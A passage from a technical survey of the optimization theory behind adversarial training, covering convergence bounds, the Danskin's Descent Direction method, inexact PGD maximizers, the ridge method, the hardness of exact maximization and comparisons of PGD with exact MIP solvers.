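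The general argument bounds the change in E after one step. If G² bounds the average squared length of the gradients that the training program uses, then on average

E(next θ) ≤ E(θ) − (η/2)|∇E(θ)|² + ρη²G².

The second term is the progress and the third is the cost of overshooting. Adding this up over T steps shows that the average of |∇E|² is at most

2(E₀ − E_min)/(ηT) + 2ρηG²,

where E₀ is the starting value of E and E_min its lowest. With a constant learning rate the last term never shrinks, however long training lasts. The guarantee therefore requires a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, or one that decreases during training so that the sum of the rates grows without limit while the sum of their squares grows more slowly. With the rate 1/√T, both terms shrink like 1/√T and the length of ∇E shrinks like T^(−1/4). Halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. The longer paper by Davis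 and Drusvyatskiy, *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018), extends this bound to a wider family of methods and describes them as approximate descent on the envelope. *Stochastic Methods for Composite and Weakly Convex Optimization Problems* (2017) had already proved convergence with probability 1 for related methods, but without a rate.

This theorem is a sounder basis for adversarial training than the false corollary because it allows ties and steps that increase the robust loss. Its guarantee is modest, however, because it covers the average over all steps, so the final parameters may be worse than the average, and a nearly stationary point can still have a high robust loss. The theorem also assumes exact maximizers and a loss that is smooth in the parameters. ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption in a way that matters. A ReLU unit multiplied by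 a negative weight contributes a concave kink, like that of −|θ| at zero, and adding a quadratic term cannot make such a function convex.

### Oscillation in linear models and networks

Adversarial training can also fail to converge if the learner fully re-optimizes against each attack. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) treats training as alternating best responses. The adversary finds the worst perturbations for the current classifier, the learner replaces the classifier with the best one for those perturbed examples, and the cycle repeats. The paper proves that this procedure may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a Nash equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

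Such a cycle arises, for example, if a feature equals 0.05y, so that it points weakly toward the correct label, and ε is 0.1. If the feature's weight is positive, the attack shifts the feature to −0.05y. The learner responds best by making the weight negative, but the attack then shifts the feature to 0.15y, and the learner switches back to a positive weight. At equilibrium, the weight is zero and the perturbation cancels the feature exactly. The equilibrium falls at the tie in the ε‖w‖₁ term because the feature is smaller than ε.

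The outer step changes the weight much less than a best response would. In this example, gradient descent moves a positive weight down at a rate proportional to 0.05 and a negative weight up at a rate proportional to 0.15. Near zero, the weight therefore takes about three steps down for each step up, and it jitters by an amount proportional to the learning rate. The non-convergence of best responses thus overstates the problem for ordinary training.

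Feng and Paudice study actual gradient steps with exact maximizers. They show that if some linear classifier labels every example correctly under every allowed perturbation, the robust logistic loss converges to zero for any constant learning rate, at a rate of 1/t up to logarithmic factors. Li, Fang and colleagues had studied the same setting in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019), but their result required a learning rate exponentially small in the square root of the number of features.

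Feng and Paudice also prove that on some datasets the robust loss rises infinitely often, even though it converges. In ordinary logistic regression with a large learning rate, by contrast, the loss may rise at first but falls at every step after a certain time. No single convergence rate holds for every dataset. For any radius and any number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the robust loss stays above a positive constant through step T, and this constant depends only on the radius.

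Splitting the data into batches can add another cycle. In the earlier batch of four, where one example has the loss θ₁ + 2δθ₂ and the others have θ₁, the step at a tie lowered φ only because the losses were averaged. If the first example forms a batch alone, its step moves θ₂ from zero to −2η and leaves the average robust loss unchanged. The other three examples don't change θ₂, so it stays there until the first example returns in the next pass and moves it back to zero. With a constant learning rate, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

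For neural networks the evidence is less direct. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) finds that when the perturbation radius is large, the parameter gradients do not vanish late in training. Kinks in the robust loss would produce this pattern, because even at a minimum, the gradient at each tied perturbation can be large. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei and colleagues (2022) measure larger and more variable gradients than in ordinary training, and note that the variability slows stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the usual optimizer. They address this by limiting how much each example contributes to a batch's gradient. Neither study isolates the effect of ties, because perturbed inputs are also harder to classify, which alone would make gradients larger and less consistent.

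Curvature measurements also cannot show how much tied worst cases matter. Feng and Paudice track the sharpness of networks during training, meaning the largest curvature of the loss in any parameter direction. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness rises and then hovers around 2/η, the limit of stability for a smooth function. In adversarial training, it rises, then oscillates and drifts down to well below 2/η. This does not show that training is stable, because they compute sharpness with the adversarial examples held fixed, as is standard, which leaves out the kinks that appear when the worst perturbation changes. For θ₁ + 2δθ₂, the sharpness is zero everywhere, yet φ can rise at every second step.

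### Danskin's Descent Direction

If one maximizer is too few, the natural remedy is to use several, as Latorre and colleagues do in DDi. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* sets out the update in a form that practitioners can follow:

1. Run the PGD attack M times on every example in the batch, each time from a different starting point.
2. For each of the M runs, compute the parameter gradient of the average loss over the batch. Call these gradients v₁ to v_M.
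3. Find nonnegative weights α₁ to α_M that add up to 1 and make the combination v* = α₁v₁ + … + α_M v_M as short as possible.
4. Divide v* by its length and take one step of size η in the opposite direction.

The shortest combination, v*, is the right choice because v* · vₘ is at least |v*|² for every m. Otherwise, shifting a little weight toward vₘ would give a shorter vector. If v* is not zero, a small enough step along −v* therefore lowers the loss at all M perturbations. If the M runs include every maximizer, the step also lowers φ, and no other direction lowers it faster. If v* is zero, no direction lowers the loss to first order at all M perturbations.

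In the example, two attacks that return δ = 1 and δ = −1 give the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). The shortest combination takes half of each and equals (1, 0), so the step lowers φ by η. But if the attacks return δ = 1 and δ = ½, the shortest combination is the gradient at δ = ½, and φ rises. DDi thus needs attacks that find maximizers whose gradients partly cancel. If M attacks return random points in [−1, 1], the probability that the step raises φ is 2 · (3/8)^M, which is 75% with one attack, 28% with two and 1.5% with five. Real networks may have ties in many directions at once, and M gradients can cancel only some of them. The amount of computation also grows with M, because each run needs its own attack and parameter gradient.

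Latorre and colleagues test DDi against PGD training on CIFAR-10. In networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, DDi raises robust accuracy faster early in training and makes training more stable. PGD training still does better in networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The networks that benefit from DDi come closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions. ReLU units are not smooth, and batch normalization rescales signals using statistics of the current batch, so each example's loss during training depends on the perturbations of the others. Cevher, one of the method's inventors, says in his lecture that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter".

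A separate test suggests that part of DDi's apparent benefit can come from the normalization in step 4. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* applies DDi to DeBERTa, a language model used here to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the PGD attacks acting on the numerical representation of the words. The resulting classifier seems much more robust than an ordinary one, but it also gives its predicted class an average probability of 99.97% on clean reviews, compared with 96.98% without the normalization. At such extreme confidence, the probabilities barely change when the wording does, so an attack that searches for changes that lower them has little to guide it.

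To remove this obstacle, the researchers divide the model's class scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This calibration lowers the model's confidence but never changes which class ranks first. They search for adversarial reviews on the calibrated copy and then test the original model on them. The table gives accuracy in percent under four attacks that replace words or letters.

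| Training | How the attack searches | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Directly | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| DDi | Directly | 39.2 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| DDi | On the calibrated copy | 31.8 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| PGD with normalized steps | Directly | 39.9 | 58.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| PGD with normalized steps | On the calibrated copy | 33.7 | 17.7 | 25.2 | 25.7 |

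After calibration, nearly all of DDi's advantage over ordinary training disappears. The comparison with PGD training is more informative about the step direction because both methods normalize. PGD training beats DDi by two to three points under three of the four attacks, while DDi leads by less than one point under TextFooler. Some of these differences are within the reported spread. Combining several gradients did not clearly improve robustness on this task.

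## The parameter gradient at an approximate worst case

The guarantees so far assume that the attack returns an exact maximizer. A real attack returns a perturbation δ̂ whose loss is below the robust loss by the inner gap ν, and the outer step uses the gradient v = ∇g(θ, δ̂). Danskin's theorem does not apply to v, because it covers only gradients at maximizers. If the loss as a function of δ has a single, sharply curved peak, the gradient error shrinks with the gap. Otherwise v can point in the wrong direction even when the gap is tiny, although a weaker guarantee about training as a whole still holds.

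### A bound on the gradient error

Suppose that S is convex and that g is μ-strongly concave in δ, which means that it curves downward at least as sharply as −(μ/2)|δ|². It then has exactly one maximizer δ*, and the loss falls off around it at least quadratically:

g(θ, δ̂) ≤ φ(θ) − (μ/2)|δ̂ − δ*|².

This holds even if δ* is on the boundary of S, because no move from δ* into S raises the loss to first order. The left-hand side equals φ(θ) − ν, so the attack misses the maximizer by at most √(2ν/μ). Suppose also that the parameter gradient ∇g changes by at most M per unit of δ. Since the maximizer is unique, ∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*), and therefore

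|v − ∇φ(θ)| ≤ M√(2ν/μ).

With M = 2, μ = 4 and ν = 0.02, the attack's perturbation is within 0.1 of the worst case, and the gradient error is at most 0.2. This error bound scales with the square root of the gap ν, so halving the bound requires a gap one quarter the size.

If the error in the computed gradient v is at most e, a step along −v lowers φ at a rate of v · ∇φ, which is at least |∇φ|(|∇φ| − e). So −v is a descent direction whenever the true gradient is longer than e. For example, if the true gradient has length 0.4 and e is 0.2, v is at most 30° off and φ falls at least half as fast as along the true gradient. Similarly, v · ∇φ ≥ |v|(|v| − e), so −v is also a descent direction whenever |v| > e, which a training program could check if it were given e.

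A one-parameter example attains the bound. Let g = 2θδ − 2δ² with δ in [−1, 1], so M = 2 and μ = 4. For small θ, the maximizer is θ/2, and φ = θ²/2 with slope θ. If the attack stops at θ/2 − 0.1, the gap is 0.02 and the computed slope is θ − 0.2. When θ is between 0 and 0.2, the computed slope has the wrong sign, so a small descent step raises φ. If the attack always stops 0.1 below the maximizer, training settles at θ = 0.2 instead of at the minimum, θ = 0.

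Bolte, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact subgradient methods for semialgebraic functions*, prove that this behaviour is typical of errors that never vanish. They study steps along a vector that is always within e of a subgradient at the current point. Their functions may have kinks but must be semialgebraic, meaning that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe the graph. For small e and small steps, the parameters end up within Ceᵃ of the critical points, where C and a are positive constants that depend on the function. Both constants are 1 in the example above. They also show that, in the limit of very small steps, the function keeps falling while its subgradients are longer than e, which extends the condition on |∇φ| to functions with kinks.

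Their theorem has two restrictions that matter for classifiers. First, for some positive e, the points with subgradients of norm at most e must form a bounded set. Logistic loss on separable data violates this because the loss flattens as the weights grow. Second, e must be small compared with the subgradients away from the minimum. For |θ|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, an error greater than 1 can reverse every step.

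### Convergence under strong concavity

Strong concavity also lets gradient ascent reduce the gap quickly. According to *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019), reaching a gap of ν takes a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ν), where the condition number κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature in δ to μ. Halving the gradient error requires reducing the gap to a quarter of its size, which therefore takes a fixed number of extra steps, however small the gap already is.

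*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses the same reasoning to prove convergence for You Only Propagate Once (YOPO), a faster form of adversarial training. A PGD attack runs the whole network forward and backward for every step. YOPO makes m of these full passes and takes n steps after each one. These steps need less computation because they recompute only the first layer's gradient and reuse the stored gradient of the later layers, so they follow a slightly outdated direction.

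Their theorem assumes that g is strongly concave in δ, that its gradients change at a bounded rate, and that batch sampling adds noise of bounded variance. Under these assumptions φ has no kinks, and its gradient changes by at most M²/μ per unit of θ, plus the rate at which g's gradient changes with θ when δ is fixed. For example, subtracting (μ/2)δ² from the loss θ₁ + 2δθ₂ makes it strongly concave in δ and changes the robust loss from θ₁ + 2|θ₂| to θ₁ + 2θ₂²/μ for |θ₂| up to μ/2. The parabola that replaces the kink has curvature 4/μ, which equals M²/μ here. As μ shrinks, the parabola narrows and approaches the kink.

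Seidman and colleagues bound the average squared length of ∇φ over N updates by a term that shrinks like 1/√N plus a floor that does not shrink. The floor comes from the inexact attack and has two parts:

- (1 − μ/L)^(mn+1), times a constant, where L is the largest curvature in δ. It falls with the total number of attack steps, mn.
- (n − 1)², times another constant. It grows with n because the stored gradient becomes more outdated.

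The floor therefore suggests that too many low-compute steps per pass are harmful, and an experiment on MNIST supports this. With m fixed at 5 or 10, robust accuracy after ten epochs drops quickly once n exceeds a certain value. The theorem predicts this pattern but doesn't give a useful number, because its constant for outdated gradients grows exponentially with depth. For a ten-layer network in which each layer at most doubles distances, the constant is about 70 billion.

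Two steps in the proof also need correcting. The lemma on gradient error uses the mean squared length of the input gradients where the argument supports only its square root, which affects the constants in the floor but not its dependence on m and n. The other step assumes that the input gradient is zero at the maximizer, which can be false on the boundary of S. At the worst corner of the two-pixel image, for example, the slopes are 0.06 and −0.03. The bound M√(2ν/μ) avoids this problem because it uses the gap rather than the input gradient. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC), a convergence score, also avoids it because it is zero at such a corner even though the input gradient is not.

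### Why network losses are not strongly concave

A ReLU network with cross-entropy loss cannot meet the strong concavity assumption. On each region where the network is linear in its input, the loss is convex in δ, so it cannot also be strongly concave there. Even logistic regression fails for the same reason. Seidman and colleagues exclude ReLU by assuming smooth activation functions, but smoothness alone does not make the loss concave. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks tend to be nearly linear over small balls. If a smooth network is nearly linear over such a ball, its cross-entropy there is close to a convex function.

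Measurements on trained networks also contradict the assumption. Mądry and colleagues ran many PGD attacks on the same image and found maxima about as far apart as random points in the ball. On the line between two maxima, the loss was lower in the middle than at the ends, whereas a strongly concave loss would be higher in the middle than the average of the two ends. There may even be infinitely many maximizers. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* points out that the usual radius is much larger than the distance from many images to the nearest decision boundary. The ball then contains a region of misclassified inputs, and depending on the loss function, much of that region can be at or near the maximum.

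The derivation of the bound also works under the weaker assumption that the loss falls off quadratically around δ*. But if the loss has several separate peaks, an attack can have a small gap and still be far from the maximizer. On the two-pixel image, an attack that stops at (8, −5) has a gap of 0.09 and is 3 levels from the worst corner, (8, −8). An attack that stops at (−8, 8) has a gap of 0.16, less than twice as large, but is almost 23 levels from that corner. The parameter gradients at perturbations this far apart may be very different.

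### A small gap and a wrong direction

The loss g = θ₁ + 2δθ₂, with robust loss φ = θ₁ + 2|θ₂|, shows how bad this can be. Let θ₂ = t for a small positive t. There is no tie: δ = 1 is the only maximizer, and φ has gradient (1, 2). Suppose the attack returns δ = −1, where the loss is θ₁ − 2t. The gap is only 4t, but the gradient at δ = −1 is (1, −2), and an outer step moves the parameters to (θ₁ − η, t + 2η). The robust loss becomes

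φ = (θ₁ − η) + 2(t + 2η) = θ₁ + 2t + 3η,

a rise of 3η for every learning rate η. For the exact maximizer, the step raised φ only if it was long enough to cross the line θ₂ = 0, so a learning rate below a limit proportional to t prevented the rise. Here a smaller learning rate does not help, because the direction itself is wrong.

With t = 0.001, the gap is 0.004. A model that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so nobody would notice a gap of this size on most training curves. But the gradient error is 4 for every t, almost twice the length of the true gradient. The step is safe only if δ is above −¼, which means a gap below 2.5t. The tolerable gap shrinks to zero as the parameters approach a tie, so no fixed accuracy of the attack guarantees descent everywhere.

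One might object that no competent attack would return δ = −1, since the loss rises steadily from there to δ = 1. Adding δ² to the loss removes the objection. With

g = θ₁ + 2δθ₂ + δ²,

the loss curves upward in δ, so both ends of the interval are local maxima whenever |θ₂| is below 1. The robust loss is the same as before plus 1, and the parameter gradients are unchanged. A PGD attack now climbs to δ = −1 from every starting point below −t. With a uniformly random start, this happens with probability (1 − t)/2, or almost half the time when t is small. The attack has then converged completely and has a tiny gap, yet the outer step still raises φ.

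### Approximate subgradients

The size of the gap limits how long such an error can last. At δ = −1 the gap is 4θ₂ for positive θ₂, and every wrong step increases θ₂ by 2η. If the gap never exceeds ν, the attack can no longer return δ = −1 once θ₂ is larger than ν/4. The wrong steps can therefore raise θ₂ to at most ν/4 + 2η, which adds at most ν/2 + 4η to the robust loss.

A general inequality explains this limit. Suppose, as in the theorem of Davis and Drusvyatskiy, that for each fixed perturbation the gradient of g in θ changes by at most ρ per unit of θ. Then for every θ′,

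φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ̂) ≥ g(θ, δ̂) + v · (θ′ − θ) − (ρ/2)|θ′ − θ|².

The first inequality holds because δ̂ is in S, and the second because of the bound on curvature in θ. Replacing g(θ, δ̂) by φ(θ) − ν gives

φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) − ν + v · (θ′ − θ) − (ρ/2)|θ′ − θ|².

This is the subgradient inequality for a weakly convex function, with ν subtracted, so v is a subgradient of φ up to an error of ν. The derivation requires no assumption about how the loss varies with δ. The perturbation need not be near a global maximizer, or even be a local one.

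If g is convex in θ, the quadratic term drops out. For a minimizer θ° of φ, the inequality then gives

v · (θ − θ°) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ°) − ν,

so a small enough step brings the parameters closer to θ° as long as φ is more than ν above its minimum. An attack with a fixed gap can thus still guide training to a robust loss close to that level. It cannot guarantee anything below it.

The inequality also implies that v, even if it is the wrong gradient at θ, is close to a true subgradient of φ at a nearby point. Let u minimize φ(u) − v · u + ρ|u − θ|². Zero must be a subgradient of this expression at its minimum, so v − 2ρ(u − θ) is a true subgradient of φ at u. Since the minimized expression is no larger at u than at θ, the inequality limits the distance between them to √(2ν/ρ). Hence φ has a true subgradient at u within √(8ρν) of v. With ρ = 1 and ν = 0.02, the gradient is off by at most 0.4 and u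 is at most 0.2 from θ. In the example, (1, −2) is the exact gradient of φ on the other side of the kink, just over t away.

The example still falls outside the theorem of Bolte and colleagues, which measures the error against subgradients at the current point. That error is 4, however small the gap is. A convergence proof based on the gap has to use the inequality itself.

### Convergence with an approximate maximizer

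Jin and colleagues give such a proof. Their algorithm uses a maximization oracle, a procedure that returns, for any parameters, a perturbation with a gap of at most ν. Each step calls the oracle, holds the perturbation fixed and moves θ against the gradient. After T steps, the algorithm returns the parameters from a randomly chosen step. The theorem assumes that the gradients of g change by at most ρ per unit of distance and are never longer than G.

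They measure progress with the Moreau envelope E, the smoothed version of φ that also appears in the analysis by Davis and Drusvyatskiy. The proof is nearly the same, except that the subgradient inequality now contains ν. One step therefore satisfies

E(next θ) ≤ E(θ) − (η/2)|∇E(θ)|² + 2ρην + ρη²G².

The envelope falls if |∇E|² is greater than 4ρν + 2ρηG². Adding up the steps bounds the average of |∇E|² by

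2(E₀ − E_min)/(ηT) + 2ρηG² + 4ρν.

With a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, the first two terms shrink like 1/√T, as they do for exact maximizers. The last term, 4ρν, remains however long training lasts.

For ρ = 10 and ν = 0.02, the last term is 0.8, which allows an envelope gradient with a length of about 0.9. The returned parameters are then about 0.045 from a point where φ has a subgradient no longer than 0.9. To reduce that length to 0.09, the gap would have to be a hundred times smaller. The bound M√(2ν/μ) has the same square-root dependence on the gap, but here it does not require strong concavity.

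The proof adds up the gaps of successive steps, so the average gap matters more than the largest one. The gap for a batch is likewise the average over its examples. An attack may therefore fail badly on a few images, or early in training, without much effect on the final term. By this measure, the wrong directions near a tie are tolerable because the attack can produce them only while the loss difference is small.

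The theorem does not specify how to build the oracle. Jin and colleagues describe it as an easier special case when the inner maximization has an efficient approximate solution. For a strongly concave loss, gradient ascent is such an oracle. For a neural network, a PGD attack has no guaranteed limit on the gap, and a loss that stops rising only shows that the attack has reached a local maximum or a flat region. The bound is therefore useful only with separate evidence of how far PGD attacks fall short of the global maximum.

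### Treating a local maximum as a global one

Mądry and colleagues propose a way to use Danskin's theorem when PGD reaches only a local maximum. They consider a subset S′ of S on which that local maximum is also the global one, apply the theorem to S′, and conclude that the gradient gives a descent direction for the problem in which the adversary must stay inside S′.

If the local maximum is strict, choosing a small enough S′ avoids the error in their corollary, because S′ then contains no other maximizer. With no ties, the step lowers the worst-case loss over S′, φ_S′(θ) = max over δ in S′ of g(θ, δ). But φ_S′ is only a lower bound on φ, so lowering it need not lower φ.

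The loss with the added δ² shows the difference. Let θ₂ = t, and suppose the attack ends at δ = −1. When t < ½, δ = −1 is the unique maximizer on S′ = [−1, −½]. A small outer step then lowers φ_S′ by 5η but raises φ by 3η, because the true maximizer, δ = 1, is outside S′.

The argument also proves too much, because it would justify training on random noise or on the clean image with δ = 0. S′ can shrink to the single point δ̂, and every perturbation is the global maximizer on a set that contains only itself. In each case the step lowers the loss at the chosen input, as any gradient step does. Mądry and colleagues make essentially this claim when they add that the step reduces the loss at the particular adversarial example and so makes progress towards a robust model. Whether it makes such progress depends on how close φ_S′ is to φ. The difference between them at the current parameters is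 the inner gap.

S′ also changes from step to step. A new random start may lead to another local maximum, and updating the parameters may change the maxima themselves. Each step then lowers a different function, so the steps together need not lower any one of them. In the example, a step at δ = −1 lowers the loss there by 5η and raises the loss at δ = 1 by 3η, while a step at δ = 1 does the reverse.

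Random starts can still help such steps cancel out. In this example, the attack ends at δ = 1 with probability (1 + θ₂)/2 and at δ = −1 otherwise, so the average gradient is (1, 2θ₂). On average, training therefore follows the gradient of θ₁ + θ₂², which also has its lowest values at θ₂ = 0 but pulls the parameters there much more weakly than 2|θ₂| does. With a constant learning rate η, θ₂ ends up fluctuating around zero with a typical size of √η. For η = 0.01 that is 0.1, while exact maximizers would keep θ₂ within 0.02 of zero. Training still lowers the robust loss here because of the averaging over random starts, which the argument about S′ leaves out.

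### Kinks in the network

A search for the maximum can end exactly on a kink of a ReLU or max-pooling unit. This weakens the other fix that Mądry and colleagues offer, their claim that training will not meet these kinks because they have measure zero.

*Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems* (Pauwels, 2021) gives an example in which the maximizer lies on a kink of the loss for every parameter. In the notation used here, the loss is g = −|θ − δ|. Its kinks lie on the line δ = θ, which has measure zero in the plane, but for every θ the unique maximizer is δ = θ, which is on that line. The robust loss φ is zero everywhere, so its slope is zero. But if we hold δ at the maximizer and differentiate in θ, every number from −1 to 1 is a valid generalized derivative. The derivative at the maximizer therefore does not determine the slope of φ, even though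 the maximizer is unique.

Pauwels resolves the ambiguity by differentiating in θ and δ together. He uses the Clarke subdifferential, which at a kink contains the limits of nearby gradients and all their weighted averages. He selects the elements of the form (u, 0), which have no slope in the perturbation, and uses u for the outer step. The example loss −|θ − δ| has gradient (−1, 1) on one side of its kink and (1, −1) on the other, so the only weighted average of this form is (0, 0), which gives the correct slope, u = 0.

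This procedure, which he calls the ridge method, provably works for definable losses. These include semialgebraic functions and, in a suitable version of the theory, functions built with exponentials. He notes that most objectives in applications are definable. The theorem assumes exact global maximizers, learning rates that tend to zero but have an infinite sum, and parameters that stay bounded. Under these conditions the robust loss converges, and at every point that the parameters keep returning to, some weighted average of the vectors u over the maximizers is zero. For a smooth loss, this holds exactly when no direction lowers the loss at every maximizer to first order. His maximization has no constraint set, but one can include S by evaluating the loss at the projection of δ onto S and subtracting the distance from δ to S.

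His result also gives a correct version of the claim about measure zero. For a definable loss, the formula returns only the ordinary gradient of φ, except on finitely many lower-dimensional surfaces in parameter space. The set that can be neglected is this set of exceptional parameters, and only if the program selects the subgradient properly. On these surfaces the formula can be badly wrong. In one of his examples, the robust loss is zero everywhere, yet the formula allows any real number as the slope at θ = 0.

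The proof depends on definability. Pauwels constructs a loss that is not definable, for which φ(θ) = θ on the interval from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. The maximizer is unique except at countably many values of θ. Yet the formula still allows u = 0 at every point, so the method may stop wherever it starts. An ordinary network would not produce such a function, but the example shows that rare kinks and mostly unique maximizers are not enough for a proof.

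Unlike the ridge method, standard software differentiates the loss at a fixed perturbation and doesn't look for a joint subgradient of the form (u, 0). More importantly, the attack in practical training is inexact, so near a kink the computed slope can be wrong even without ties or separate peaks. Adding θ/4 to the example gives g = −|θ − δ| + θ/4 and φ = θ/4, so the true slope is ¼ everywhere. If the attack stops at δ = θ − 0.001, the gap is only 0.001, but the computed slope is −¾, so the step raises φ. If it stops at δ = θ + 0.001, the computed slope is 1¼, which has the right sign but is five times the true slope. If misses are equally likely on both sides, the computed slopes average out to the correct one, but if the attack always stops below θ, every step raises φ, however small the gap.

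The inequality for approximate subgradients does not apply here, because it requires a bound on how sharply the loss curves downward in θ, and −|θ − δ| has a downward kink at θ = δ, where no such bound holds. A ReLU network can contain such kinks, since −|θ − δ| = −ReLU(θ − δ) − ReLU(δ − θ). Jin and colleagues assume a smooth loss and Pauwels assumes an exact maximizer, so neither theorem covers a PGD attack on a ReLU network.

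## How close projected-gradient attacks come to the worst case

Measuring the inner gap ν of a PGD attack requires knowing the highest loss, which no known method can compute for networks of the size people normally train. Researchers instead estimate the gap by repeating the attack or running stronger ones. On small networks, they can compare the attack's result with an exact solver's.

### Restarting the attack

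Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image, they started from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ ball and continued every run until the loss stopped rising. The maxima were far apart, but the final losses for each image were similar, with no outliers.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack relying only on input gradients will find much higher maxima. A network that resists PGD would then resist all such attacks. They compare this focus on first-order attacks to cryptography, which considers only adversaries with limited computing time. They accept that there may be isolated maxima with a much higher loss that gradient-based attacks would not find.

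Their own accuracy figures show that a single PGD run misses many adversarial examples. The table gives the accuracy of their PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3.

| Steps per run | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Clean accuracy is 98.8%, so the first attack fools the network on an additional 5.6% of test images and the last on an additional 9.5%. A single run of 40 steps therefore finds only about three fifths of the errors that the longest attack finds. One likely reason is that each step moves a pixel by 0.01, so 40 steps can move it only 0.4, while the ball is 0.6 wide. The seven-step attack on the CIFAR-10 network falls short in a similar way, since accuracy drops from 50.0% to 45.8% with twenty steps.

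These drops can occur even when the losses are tightly grouped, because accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary the perturbed input falls. Suppose there are two classes, and one run lowers the correct label's probability to 0.51 while another lowers it to 0.49. The losses are 0.67 and 0.71, but only the second run changes the prediction. The losses can also differ widely with no difference in accuracy. If an attack lowers the correct label's probability to 0.40 and the worst perturbation lowers it to 0.01, both cause a misclassification, yet the inner gap is 3.7. An accuracy gap therefore does not measure ν, and either can be small when the other is large.

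### Why restarts can agree on the wrong value

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives max(θδ, 0)², with δ in [−1, 1], as a simple loss on which an attack can stop far from the maximum. At θ = 1 the maximum is at δ = 1, but δ = 0 also satisfies the first-order condition for a maximum. The loss is flat for every negative δ, so half of all random starts never move.

A few restarts solve the problem with one coordinate but may not with 20, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Suppose each of 20 coordinates lies in [−1, 1], and the loss is the smallest coordinate if that is positive and zero otherwise, which a ReLU network can compute. The maximum loss is 1, reached when every coordinate equals 1. But the loss is flat wherever any coordinate is negative, so an attack has a gradient to follow only if all 20 start out positive, which happens about once in a million random starts.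 With 100,000 restarts, there is a 91% chance that every run ends at the same loss, zero.

If a fraction p of the ball leads to a higher maximum, N independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 100,000, this is below 5% only if p is above about 0.00003. The restart experiment thus limits how much of the ball can lead to a higher maximum, but not how high that maximum can be.

### The hardness of exact maximization

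Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that no efficient method can find every such maximum unless P = NP, because deciding whether some allowed ℓ∞ perturbation changes a ReLU classifier's answer is NP-complete. Their proof extends a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues about linear properties of ReLU networks. ReLU units can compute logical operations, so a network can evaluate any Boolean formula, with the input standing for the truth values of the variables. If the network changes its answer only when the formula is true, an adversarial example is a solution to the formula, so finding one solves 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

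Computing the robust loss φ at an input is at least as hard as deciding whether that input has an adversarial example. With two classes, a perturbation fools the network when it raises the cross-entropy above 0.69, so an adversarial example exists exactly when φ is above 0.69.

Training is even harder in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi show that finding parameters that make a network robust at even one input is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and that computer scientists believe is larger. The extra difficulty arises because the parameters are chosen first and must then work against every perturbation.

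These theorems rule out a general guarantee for PGD, but they concern the hardest networks, and their proofs use networks built to encode formulas. Trained networks may be much easier to attack.

### Comparison with exact solvers

For some trained networks the true answer is available. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The layers between ReLU units are already linear. For a ReLU unit with input x and output y = max(x, 0), the method first computes bounds l ≤ x ≤ u that hold for every allowed perturbation. If l is at least 0, then y = x, and if u is at most 0, then y = 0. Otherwise the unit needs a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

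y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. The solver searches over the values of a and, given enough time, returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. Its running time depends more on the number of undecided units than on the size of the network. In one PGD-trained network with 400 ReLUs, only about 55 are undecided for a typical image.

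The table compares PGD with this solver. The last column, calculated from the error rates, gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD misses. An image is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly when clean but misclassifies it under some allowed perturbation. Ranges appear where the solver reached its 20-minute time limit on some images. "Certified" training minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss at the perturbation an attack finds.

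| Data and training | ReLUs | ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 400 | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| MNIST, PGD | 4,804 | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| MNIST, certified | 4,804 | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, certified | 4,804 | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
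| MNIST, certified | 4,804 | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, certified | 4,804 | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, certified | 107,496 | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

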